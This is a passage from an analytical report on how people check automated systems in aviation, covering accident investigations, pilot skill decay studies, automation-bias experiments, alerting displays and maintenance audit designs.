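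Requiring a second person's approval would also have had mixed results. At Cali, the other pilot might have noticed the line to Bogotá if the first had asked for approval. At Charlotte, a second inspector would have helped only by checking the manual instead of accepting the shortened procedure. At Überlingen, more opinions in the cockpit might only have used up time.

Time pressure was avoidable in some accidents. American 965's crew could have declined the new runway or abandoned the approach, but nobody on Qantas 72 could have delayed the flight control computers' command to pitch the Airbus down. Investigators who cite "time pressure" as the cause of both would miss this difference, so they could also miss that the two accidents need different remedies. An airline can teach pilots to refuse a hurried approach, but only the manufacturer could redesign the Airbus software, which it later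 did.

Machine learning could make misunderstanding more common. The FMS's treatment of the letter R was confusing, but it followed a rule that an instructor could have explained in a minute. When an image model mistakes a crack for paint, there may be no simple rule that explains the error.

### Hindsight

Investigators know how the flight ended, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they did at the time. The small metal particle found in the hangar before the G-REDL accident might have had a harmless source, and its importance became obvious only afterwards. Attributing the indication to paint looks like a serious misjudgement after United 1175, but a fair assessment would require knowing how many similar indications really were paint.

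Suppose inspectors see 500 indications on blades that could be paint or a crack, and only one is a crack. An inspector who calls them all paint will be right 499 times but will miss the crack. If blades are expensive to replace but easy to test again, the best response is probably to retest all 500. An accident report can show that the inspector was wrong about one blade, but without the other 499 it cannot show whether the inspector's judgement was generally poor.

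Hindsight also affects claims about what would have prevented an accident, though some are well founded. If the mechanic at Charlotte had followed the whole procedure, a specific step would probably have revealed the restricted elevator. The claim that American 965 would have cleared the mountain with its speedbrakes retracted is much less certain, because that depends on the pilots' exact control movements in the last few seconds. The claim that "the crew should have noticed" is weaker still, unless investigators can show that similar crews usually do notice.

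### The flights that nobody investigates

Accident investigations cover only flights where something went wrong, so a check that works 99.9% of the time will still have failed in nearly every case that investigators see. The captain of American 965 had flown into Cali 13 times before without incident. Aeronautica Civil thought both pilots had probably accepted similar last-minute offers before and landed safely.

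Airbus had received 13 reports since January 2010 of wrong starting positions, as in the AirAsia case, on aircraft without its upgrade. The ATSB believes pilots catch most data-entry errors, but nobody counted the ones they caught, so the number of reports is little help in judging how well their checks work.

The 13 reports could fit either an excellent check or a fairly poor one, depending on how often pilots enter a wrong position. As a rough illustration, if 400 aircraft each made two flights a day for 2,400 days, and the pilots entered a position before every flight, they would have made 1.92 million entries. The ATSB quotes an error rate of 1% for routine tasks that need care. At that rate, 19,200 entries would have been wrong, and the 13 that got through would be about one in 1,500. If only one entry in 10,000 was wrong, there would have been 192 errors, and about one in 15 would have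 got through.

Knowing how many hours aircraft have flown does not tell us how often pilots recover from computer failures. Qantas 72 was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, according to the ATSB report quoted in Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*. The failure was therefore very rare, but a single case cannot establish a recovery rate. The ATSB had also identified two similar faults in air-data units that did not make the aircraft dive, and events like these rarely become widely known.

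## Surveys, voluntary reports and skill tests

Accident reports seldom show whether a pilot who missed an error would have caught it with more practice. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation takes that practice away. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck, and considered only rule-based automation.

### Bainbridge's argument

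Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the automation and take over if it fails. Both jobs need skills that the operator used to practise on every shift.

Hand skills fade without practice, especially the timing and size of control movements. An operator who is out of practice may overcorrect after taking over and make the process swing back and forth around its target. The operator then can't easily tell whether a fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Operators build that knowledge by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Yet operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, and they then need more skill than usual.

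Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking people to monitor a computer that was installed because it makes certain decisions better than they do. They can't check those decisions by reworking them in real time, so they can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. This objection is stronger for forecasts than for FMS routes, which pilots can compare with the clearance.

Bainbridge's argument leads to two testable predictions. People who supervise automation every day should still lose the skills it has replaced. Operators who never worked by hand should do worse than the people who supervised early systems, because those early supervisors were former manual operators and could draw on their old skills. Bainbridge reported concern about the second problem but gave no measurements of it.

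### Hand-flying

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from American airlines. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each flew a full simulator beside a second pilot, who carried out routine requests but was told not to point out problems.

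The researchers based their expectations on an experiment published in 1971 by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots in instrument flying, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' scanning of instruments and handling of the controls held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight deteriorated. Airline pilots, by contrast, fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation.

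All 16 pilots in the 2014 experiment had learned to fly by hand without a flight director, but only two still sometimes practised it. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. During the arrival, pilots missed 4 of 48 speed assignments on autopilot, 11 of 48 when they steered by hand with the flight director, and 7 of 48 when they steered by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant. Hand-flying errors were rare on the approach.

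Pilots had more trouble after abandoning the approach, when they had to climb, turn and change speed in quick succession. They missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one hand-flying condition and 2 of 32 in the other. In the paper's table, the 12 misses occurred without the flight director, as one would expect, but the text reverses the two conditions. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, if somewhat rusty.

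In a larger and less reassuring test, reported in *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a simulated approach by hand, following the runway's radio beam without a flight director. Long-haul pilots flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy significantly better than total flight experience or the time since flight school. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) likewise reports that practice and training mattered when 57 Airbus pilots flew a 45-minute approach and landing scenario.

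These results support Bainbridge's claim that manual skills fade without practice, but they do not show how much of the loss automation causes. Long-haul pilots use automation intensively, but they also make only a few flights a month, so they would make few landings even without an autopilot. Both findings concern flying accuracy, so they do not show whether the less accurate pilots would be slower to notice an autopilot's error.

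### Tracking position and diagnosing faults

The 16 Boeing pilots had more difficulty with the mental work of flying. In one part of the experiment, they had to navigate from one radio beacon to the next without the flight management computer. All had learned this in training, but none ever practised it in normal flying.

Fifteen of the 16 pilots could still tune a beacon, and the same number could fly to one, so they still knew how to operate the equipment. They had trouble later, when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any recorded errors.

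The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults:

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from the assigned altitude |
| Pilot's heading display was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from the assigned heading |
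| All airspeed displays were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed every fault, but their responses were weaker. Correct altimeters were available elsewhere in the cockpit, yet five pilots did not check them, and all five strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings were false, no display in the cockpit showed the correct airspeed. Fourteen of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust, and eight went on to trigger at least four warnings. For human checks, this means that noticing a strange reading and working out which instrument to believe are separate abilities, so a test of one is a poor guide to the other.

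#### Wandering thoughts

An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes, except during the failure events, whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time when they used the flight management computer and 5% of the time when they navigated by beacon. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56).

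Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had lost skill because they were in the habit of letting the automation navigate without following along. That would fit Bainbridge's argument, but a small sample leaves the strength of the link very uncertain. The usual approximation for the 95% interval around a correlation *r* among *n* people is:

tanh(artanh *r* ± 1.96/√(*n* − 3))

With 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.09 to 0.83. The correlation also has another explanation. A pilot who is easily distracted will make more errors on the day, even with no long-term loss of skill.

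#### Decline or difficulty?

Mental skills may decline faster than hand skills, which is how the 2014 experiment is often interpreted, and the 1971 experiment found the same pattern. But the 2014 pilots had no earlier scores and no comparison group, and some may never have been good at diagnosing unusual faults. Pilots who reported practising such faults in their airline's training did no better than the others, which could mean that the training covers too few kinds of fault.

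The two kinds of skill also lack a common scale. Pilots missed 38% of speed assignments in the hardest hand-flying condition, and 38% of pilots flew the wrong heading after the beacon approach. Flying the wrong heading may well be the more serious error, but judging errors by their consequences doesn't measure how much skill the pilots had lost.

The experiment also could not test Bainbridge's second prediction, because every pilot in it had first learned to fly and navigate without the automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may no longer hold if airlines and schools reduce that early training. A fair test would compare these pilots with others of similar experience who learned on automated aircraft from the start.

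### What professionals expect

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports 231 valid responses to an EASA survey that asked aviation professionals how they would feel about working with AI. The survey was open for three weeks and closed in January 2024. EASA sent it to its AI community and advertised it online. Respondents had to work in aviation and have some link to AI. More than three-quarters had over ten years' experience, and a similar share said they worked directly with AI systems. They were volunteers with an unusual interest in the subject, so their answers may differ from those of pilots and mechanics in general.

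The survey described eight hypothetical situations. Respondents rated their comfort, trust and acceptance for each from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest). The average across all eight was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint. Of the respondents, 171 (74%) rejected at least one situation.

The lowest average, 3.62, was for a scenario about loss of skill. In 2035, an AI system keeps aircraft apart over several European countries. Air traffic controllers supervise it and train in a simulator every three months, but they intervene only about once a year. A cyberattack disables the system in heavy traffic, and the controllers must take over. About 53% of those who answered were uncomfortable with their ability to cope, and 32% were comfortable.

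EASA (2025) listed concern about declining knowledge and abilities among the survey's key findings. The concern is genuine, but the survey did not measure actual decline. It did not test respondents' skills, and the situation they rated was hypothetical. Many of them probably did not work in air traffic control, so they were imagining how another profession would cope. The attack and heavy traffic in the scenario could make even a fully practised controller uncomfortable.

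In the skill-loss situation, people rated their confidence in their own skills without an AI system, whereas in the other seven they mainly rated their confidence in an AI system or in its use. The ranking, with a score of 3.62 for skill loss, therefore doesn't show that they considered skill loss worse than, say, an AI system that monitors a pilot's heart rate.

Surveys can also overstate skill. A pilot who hasn't navigated by beacon for ten years has had no recent failures to learn from and may be overconfident. The 747 pilots could accurately report that they never practised this skill, but measuring what they could still do required a simulator.

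Other reports about pilots' skills need the same caution. *ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports that an ICAO-sponsored working group found many pilots too reliant on automation and weak in basic hand-flying. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* describes a survey presented in 2025 and claims that skills are declining even among experienced instructors. It attributes the decline to restrictive airline policies and pilots' fear that flight-data monitoring will flag their hand-flying. Pilots are well placed to say what discourages them from practising, but skill tests are needed to check their opinion that skills are declining.

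### When crews say their checks lapse

Voluntary reports are closer to actual operations because they describe events that happened. In the United States, pilots can send them to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). In *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues analysed 200 reports that airline crews submitted between 1992 and 1996. In each, a crew had failed to watch the flight path, the automation or another aircraft system closely enough. All the automation in these reports was rule-based.

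About 76% of the lapses began during a climb, descent or approach, or between receiving a descent clearance and starting to descend. In a typical report, the crew set the lower altitude on the autopilot panel and expected the aircraft to descend in time to meet an altitude limit at a waypoint, but it stayed high and nobody noticed.

Crews often described being busy with something else. Of the 170 reports that mentioned other flight tasks, 76 involved programming or adjusting the automation, 72 radio calls and 67 checklists, charts or paperwork. Programming the FMS was the most common single task, with 52 reports. The FMS is supposed to reduce the crew's workload, but setting it up can take both pilots' attention away from the flight path.

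Workload is only part of the explanation. In 40% of the reports, crews mentioned at most one other task, and Sumwalt and colleagues concluded that lapses also occur in quiet periods. This is plausible, though pilots may have left some tasks, such as radio calls, out of their reports. Boredom, complacency or over-reliance on automation appeared in 24 reports, and fatigue, stress or illness in 27.

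Flight crews helped to detect the lapse in 100 of the 187 reports that gave this information, controllers in 84 and onboard warnings in 23. Crews who strayed from their altitude did so by an average of 1,100 feet, more than the 1,000 feet that normally separated aircraft at lower levels. These errors were potentially serious, but they were reported only after a check had failed.

#### Why the reports give no rate

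Calculating how often monitoring fails requires the number of failures and the number of flights or checks. Voluntary reports provide neither. For example, 200 reports would represent 2,000 lapses if crews report one in ten, but 200,000 if they report one in a thousand. Crews can't report a lapse they never noticed, and they have little reason to report one that had no effect.

The way the reports were selected is another difficulty. Sumwalt and colleagues drew about 800 reports from the database, left out those about radio and cockpit communication problems, and coded the first 200 that fitted their definition. They warn against using the results to estimate how common such errors are, even within the database.

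The 76% figure is therefore a share of these reports, not the chance of a lapse in a climb or descent. Suppose climbs, descents and approaches took up 30% of the crews' time. Reports per hour would then be about seven times as frequent in those phases as in the rest of the flight. If they took up 60%, as they might on short flights, the ratio would be only about two:

(0.76/0.30) ÷ (0.24/0.70) ≈ 7.4

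(0.76/0.60) ÷ (0.24/0.40) ≈ 2.1

Even these ratios would cover only reported lapses. If a pilot stops watching the altitude in level cruise, the autopilot will probably hold it and nobody will have anything to report. The same inattention near the end of a climb can let the aircraft go through its assigned altitude, where a controller will see it. The reports are still good evidence that checks lapse while crews program the FMS in a descent, and airlines don't need an exact rate to see that this is a bad time for both pilots to look down.

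### Mechanics and inspectors

The evidence on whether mechanics and inspectors lose skill is mostly opinion. EASA's survey included a maintenance scenario in which a drone scans an aircraft made of a new material, and an AI system marks each part of the structure green, amber or red. The mechanic must then sign that the aircraft is airworthy. The average rating was 4.36. About 49% of those who answered would accept relying on the system, and 35% would not.

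Those who objected wrote mostly about responsibility, human oversight and not knowing how the system reached its answer. Some mentioned loss of skill or practical experience, but too rarely for Berlenga to list either among the main reasons. That may be because the mechanic has no older skill to lose in this situation, since EASA says the existing methods of assessing the structure do not work on the new material.

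AVM Magazine's *Human Factors for Maintainers in a Digital World* (2025) collects the views of a maintenance company's president, two human-factors specialists and an engineer from TeamViewer, which sells digital tools for technicians. The engineer lists over-reliance and reduced skill among the risks of AI-based predictive maintenance. One of the specialists says such systems change the technician's role from solving problems to interpreting probabilities. If so, mechanics would get less practice at diagnosis, the kind of mental skill the 747 pilots had trouble with. The article offers no measurements, so it supports only a hypothesis about mechanics.

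Bainbridge's argument probably applies to some maintenance skills more than others. A mechanic who receives an AI system's diagnosis still removes the pump and tests the wiring by hand, so those skills stay in use. An inspector who looks only at images that software has marked still practises judging possible cracks, but no longer practises searching for them. In Sandia's trial, where inspectors searched without software, most were weaker at searching than at judging.

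An airline could measure the effect by testing inspectors on parts with known cracks before it introduces the software, then testing them again a year later with the software switched off. The second test should use different parts of similar difficulty, so that inspectors can't remember where the cracks were. The airline would also have to test a group who had worked without the software all year, because scores can change for other reasons, such as a new training course. If it skips the first test, it can't find out later how well its inspectors searched before they had the software.

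## Changes that have been tested

### Adding a second person

In *Automation*, Skitka tested whether adding a second person helps. Of the 144 students in the study, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. A simulated aid alerted them when something needed a response, but it failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

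The students made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each, and pairs did not do significantly better than individuals. If a student working alone misses about 31% of the unannounced events, and a partner's misses are independent, both should miss only about 10%, or 0.6 events out of six. Given the spread of the scores, the experiment could have failed to detect a reduction of about 0.7 errors, but probably not the reduction of 1.3 expected if the misses were independent.

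One likely reason is that both partners watched the same screen and waited for the same aid to alert them. When it didn't, neither had a prompt to look at the gauges. Skitka also cites research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. In one experiment on spotting brief flashes, people made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. The co-pilots in Skitka's pairs also had multiplication problems to solve, so some may hardly have looked at the gauges.

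A companion experiment at NASA found automation bias in two-pilot crews, but it didn't test pilots working alone, so it can't show how much the second pilot helped. Student pairs are a poor substitute for airline crews, who train to divide the work and challenge each other. A second pilot does catch some errors. Dismukes and Berman found that monitoring captains caught more than a quarter of the flying pilot's deviations.

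A second pilot also shares the workload and can take over if the first falls ill. The student experiment did not test these benefits, so it does not support flying with one pilot. But an airline that wants its crews to catch more machine errors would probably do better to give the second pilot a separate source, such as the chart, than to ask both pilots to watch the same map more closely.

### Training people to expect failures

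Skitka's experiment also compared three kinds of instruction. One group learned that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and another learned that they had to. The third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| Instruction | Commission errors, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check it, and these are the errors people make | 2.59 |

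Explaining the errors to students cut commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instruction, but students who received the explanation still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Ordering students to check made no significant difference by itself, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every message from the aid, although such a prompt is easy to add and to defend in an audit.

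None of the instructions reduced omission errors. A trained person can compare a wrong instruction from the aid with a gauge because the instruction appears on the screen. But the aid produces no message for an event it misses, so the person has to make a continuous effort to watch everything. Training pilots to question what the FMS shows may therefore do little to help them catch problems it doesn't show.

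Another approach is to let trainees experience failures of the automation. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process-control system, not an aircraft, with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Trainees who had met failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. The experiment is good evidence that such training reduces complacency, but much weaker evidence that it reduces commission errors, because checking more does not guarantee a better decision.

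Training that only lowers people's trust in an aid may not be enough either, because people can apparently doubt an aid in general and still follow its wrong instructions. In the experiment with 80 students that Aviation Today described, the aid gave correct instructions 94% of the time. The students who used it estimated 82% on average, yet they followed about four of its six wrong instructions.

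Pilots who verify every output have less time for other work. Training with too many failures could also make them reject good advice. Skitka tested the students right after the instruction, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts. An airline could test this by planting a wrong FMS route, unannounced, in a routine simulator session six months after the training.

### Showing mode changes where pilots look

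Pilots look at speed and altitude much more than at the strip that shows the autopilot's modes. On a Boeing 777, the display highlights a new mode for only ten seconds, so a pilot who is looking elsewhere may see no sign that the mode has changed. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (Li, Horn and colleagues, 2020) tested a display that puts a green border around the speed, altitude or heading value that the rule-based automation is controlling.

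The 20 participants, whose flight experience ranged from 40 to 11,000 hours, watched recordings of an approach to Gatwick with the ordinary display and with the green borders. They had to call out every 10-knot change in speed, every 100-foot change in altitude and every mode change. They called out an average of 4.8 mode changes with the borders, compared with 3.5 without them. The scenario appears to have contained six, so they missed about 20% with the borders and about 42% without. They also rated the mental demand slightly lower with the borders, at 51 out of 100 instead of 58.

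The improvement is large for a simple change, but the test conditions favoured it. The participants did not fly, and they knew they were supposed to watch for mode changes. They only had to notice that the text had changed, not explain what the aircraft would do next. In earlier simulator research, pilots sometimes saw a new mode and still misunderstood it. The experiment did not test whether the borders would help with that.

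Li and colleagues warn that the borders could distract pilots from other information or confuse those used to the present display. Like mode callouts, the borders can't show that a pilot has selected the wrong altitude, and a border around the altitude could even reassure the pilot.

### Alerts that depend on where the pilot looks

Highlighting every change would soon fill the display. A more selective system can track the pilot's eyes and alert them only to changes they have not looked at. Schwerd and Schulte, in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, built a rule-based version and tested it with ten pilots in a simulated jet. The pilots flew by hand, so the experiment tested how well they watch the aircraft rather than an autopilot.

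The system remembers the value that each instrument showed when the pilot last looked at it. It then calculates how far the present value has moved:

A = 1 − exp(−|d|/c)

Here *d* is the difference between the two values and *c* is the size of change that matters, such as 200 feet. *A* is zero when the pilot has just looked and approaches 1 as the difference grows. For altitude, the system spoke an alert when *A* had been above 0.6 for two seconds. An *A* of 0.6 corresponds to a change of about 183 feet that the pilot has not seen.

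Each pilot flew for half an hour without alerts and then for half an hour with them, while simulated gusts pushed the aircraft away from its assigned altitude and speed:

| What the pilot had to notice | Average time without alerts | Average time with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude change | 0.93 s | 0.83 s |
| Speed change | 1.25 s | 1.09 s |
| New route leg | 1.01 s | 1.70 s |
| New message | 7.93 s | 3.18 s |
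| System warning | 3.96 s | 1.23 s |

The average gains for altitude and speed were small, partly because pilots usually noticed these changes before an alert could sound. The alerts are more useful when a pilot overlooks something for a long time. Most of the improvement for messages and warnings came from removing a few very long delays, but each pilot received only two warnings per flight. With the alerts, pilots held their speed significantly more accurately. They took longer to notice a new route leg and followed the route less accurately, but neither difference was significant.

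All ten pilots flew first without the alerts and then with them, so practice may explain some or all of the gains, as Schwerd and Schulte acknowledge. The comparison would have been much more convincing if half of the pilots had started with the alerts.

The system also produced false alerts, because it gave a spoken alert whenever a value had changed without the pilot seeing it, even if the value was still within the pilot's limits. Most pilots found the alerts helpful but gave low ratings for trust and transparency. Some lost trust after a few alerts they couldn't explain, and the alerts seemed to add stress for pilots who were already busy. Schwerd and Schulte had not told the pilots how the system worked. Explaining it would probably have reduced the confusion, but not the unnecessary interruptions.

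Schwerd and Schulte describe an earlier cockpit system by Lounis and colleagues that had similar problems. It compared pilots' viewing times with a database of normal viewing times and alerted pilots when they neglected an instrument. The alerts redirected pilots' attention but did not improve their performance, and false alarms lowered the system's ratings.

Eye tracking also relies on the assumption that a pilot who looks at information has taken it in. In NASA's simulator, some crews looked straight at another aircraft's symbol without noticing the conflict, and such a system would have counted them as aware of it. An airliner shows speed, altitude and modes close together on one display, so eye tracking may not even show which of them the pilot is looking at.

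### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Deciding first brings a person's check closer to an independent one. The 80-student experiment suggests how much there is to gain, although it was a laboratory task and did not test the order of work:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid reported correctly | 83 correct responses | 72 correct responses |
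| 6 events that the aid missed | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |

The students without the aid found almost every event that it missed, so the students with the aid could have found those events too. But the aid helped with the other events, and removing it would have made overall performance worse. Students who checked the gauges before seeing the aid's message could in principle have caught the events it missed and still had its help with the rest, but the gauges returned to normal after ten seconds, which left little time to check them and then use the message.

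The closest evidence from aviation is the diversion experiment with a simulated AI aid. It only weakly supports having people decide before they see the AI's advice, because it did not require any participants to do so.

Results from other fields need to be applied to aviation with care, because the time available differs so much. Someone reading a medical X-ray or an aircraft inspector examining a borescope picture can usually write down a finding before seeing the computer's answer, but a crew responding to a collision warning does not have time. Deciding first suits inspection, fuel planning and choosing a diversion airport while the aircraft still has plenty of fuel.

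The main drawback of having people decide before they see the machine's answer is the extra time, since they do the whole job before getting any help. They may also defend their first answer and reject correct advice, so a trial should count the good advice people turn down as well as the bad advice they catch. It should also hide the machine's answer until the person has recorded a decision, because on a busy night people can easily skip a rule that only asks them to think first.

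### Letting the machine check the person

Terrain warnings reverse the usual roles. The pilots fly the aircraft, directly or through the autopilot, while a computer checks for danger. This suits human attention better when the danger is rare and easy to define, because people are poor at watching for something that almost never happens, whereas a computer can make the same check on every flight. The pilots also have an active task and, when flying by hand, keep practising the skills they need if the machine fails.

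The arrangement works less well if the machine can't measure what matters. A computer can detect that an aircraft is too low, but it may not detect that the crew has misheard a clearance. It also needs data that the error hasn't affected. The terrain warning after AirAsia X 223 took off from Sydney was false because the warning system used the same wrong position as the navigation system. Finally, the warning has to come early enough, and the one near Cali came too late.

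When a machine does the checking, its false alarms interrupt people who may be doing nothing wrong. How much this matters depends on how often a crew hears them. Suppose one approach in 100,000 is heading for terrain, and the system gives a false warning on one in 10,000. About ten out of 11 warnings will be false, but a pilot who makes 200 approaches a year will hear a false one only about once in 50 years. If the false-alarm rate were one in 100, the same pilot would hear two a year and might start to ignore them.

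Wickens, Clegg and colleagues note that false alarms have harmed people's use of alerting systems more than misses have. Misses are still dangerous if people come to depend on the alert. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people rely less on a diagnostic aid as its reliability falls, but they may keep using one that is less than about 75% reliable even when they would do better to ignore it. People can also come to rely on a backup as their main cue. For example, some airline pilots seem to wait for the altitude chime before making the callout it is meant to back up.

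The same reversal in a hangar would have an inspector search a batch of images before the software checks it. If ten images show damage and the inspector finds five, software that detects 90% of damage should mark four or five of the other five, provided its misses are independent of the inspector's. It would also mark some undamaged images, which the inspector would then have to review. Because the inspector still searches every image, the method makes sense mainly for critical parts.

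### Audits in maintenance

One proposed change is to have inspectors record their findings without seeing each other's results or the software's. This is meant to keep their errors independent, and the inspector at Charlotte lost that independence when he agreed to skip steps. An airline could test the benefit by randomly assigning some jobs to a blind second inspection and showing the second inspector the first one's findings on the rest. If the blind inspections reveal more missed defects, the airline can weigh that benefit against the extra hours and the delay to the aircraft.

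Operators can check a sample of dismissed alerts, which normally nobody looks at again after an engineer has decided they are false. Suppose engineers dismiss 900 alerts in a year, and another team investigates a random 100. If the team finds one real fault, the best estimate is nine among all 900. But the 95% confidence interval for the fault rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the true number could be close to 50. One such audit can therefore reveal a serious problem but can't show that dismissals are safe.

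The operator can improve the audit by sampling the dangerous alerts more heavily. If 60 of the 900 concern rotor gearboxes, the team could investigate all 60 and one in ten of the other 840, then multiply the number of faults it finds in the second group by ten to estimate the total there. This takes 144 investigations and covers every dismissed gearbox alert. Opening a sound gearbox risks damaging it or reassembling it wrongly, so the team should start with oil tests and sensor checks.

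Planting defects measures how many cracks inspectors miss, and may also make them search better. Airport security does the same by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. If one part in a batch of 1,000 is cracked, adding nine more cracked parts raises the share of cracked parts about tenfold. According to signal detection theory, an inspector using the best criterion should then need only about a tenth as much evidence to report a crack. This should reduce misses, but it will also increase false alarms.

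Inspectors may learn to recognise the planted defects, and their scores would then overstate how well they find real ones. A planted defect left on an aircraft would be dangerous, so an airline should use images or parts that can't return to service. The airline also has to tell inspectors afterwards which defects they missed, since otherwise it will measure their performance without helping them improve.

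#### A trial of clearer maintenance records

Dela Peña (2026), in *Quantifying Safety-II in Aviation Maintenance*, tested a change to written shift handovers. A machine-learning system flagged vague entries, such as a note that a part "appears OK", and a later version also prompted staff to confirm they had read and understood the handover. The paper reports that sign-off errors fell by about 30% when the flags began and by another 28% when the prompts began, and it attributes the improvement to better communication.

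The design does not support that claim. The trial covered one site and reported no comparison group, so any other change at the site could have produced the same result. The baseline lasted only two to four weeks, during which errors were rising by an estimated 8.3% a week. At that rate they would more than double in ten weeks, so the baseline is a poor estimate of what would have happened without the system. The paper also gives about 1.5 as a typical value for a ratio that can't exceed 1.

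Clearer handovers may well prevent errors, and the prompts probably take little time. A stronger trial would collect at least a few months of baseline records, then introduce the prompts at several sites, each on a randomly chosen date, so that sites still waiting could serve as controls.
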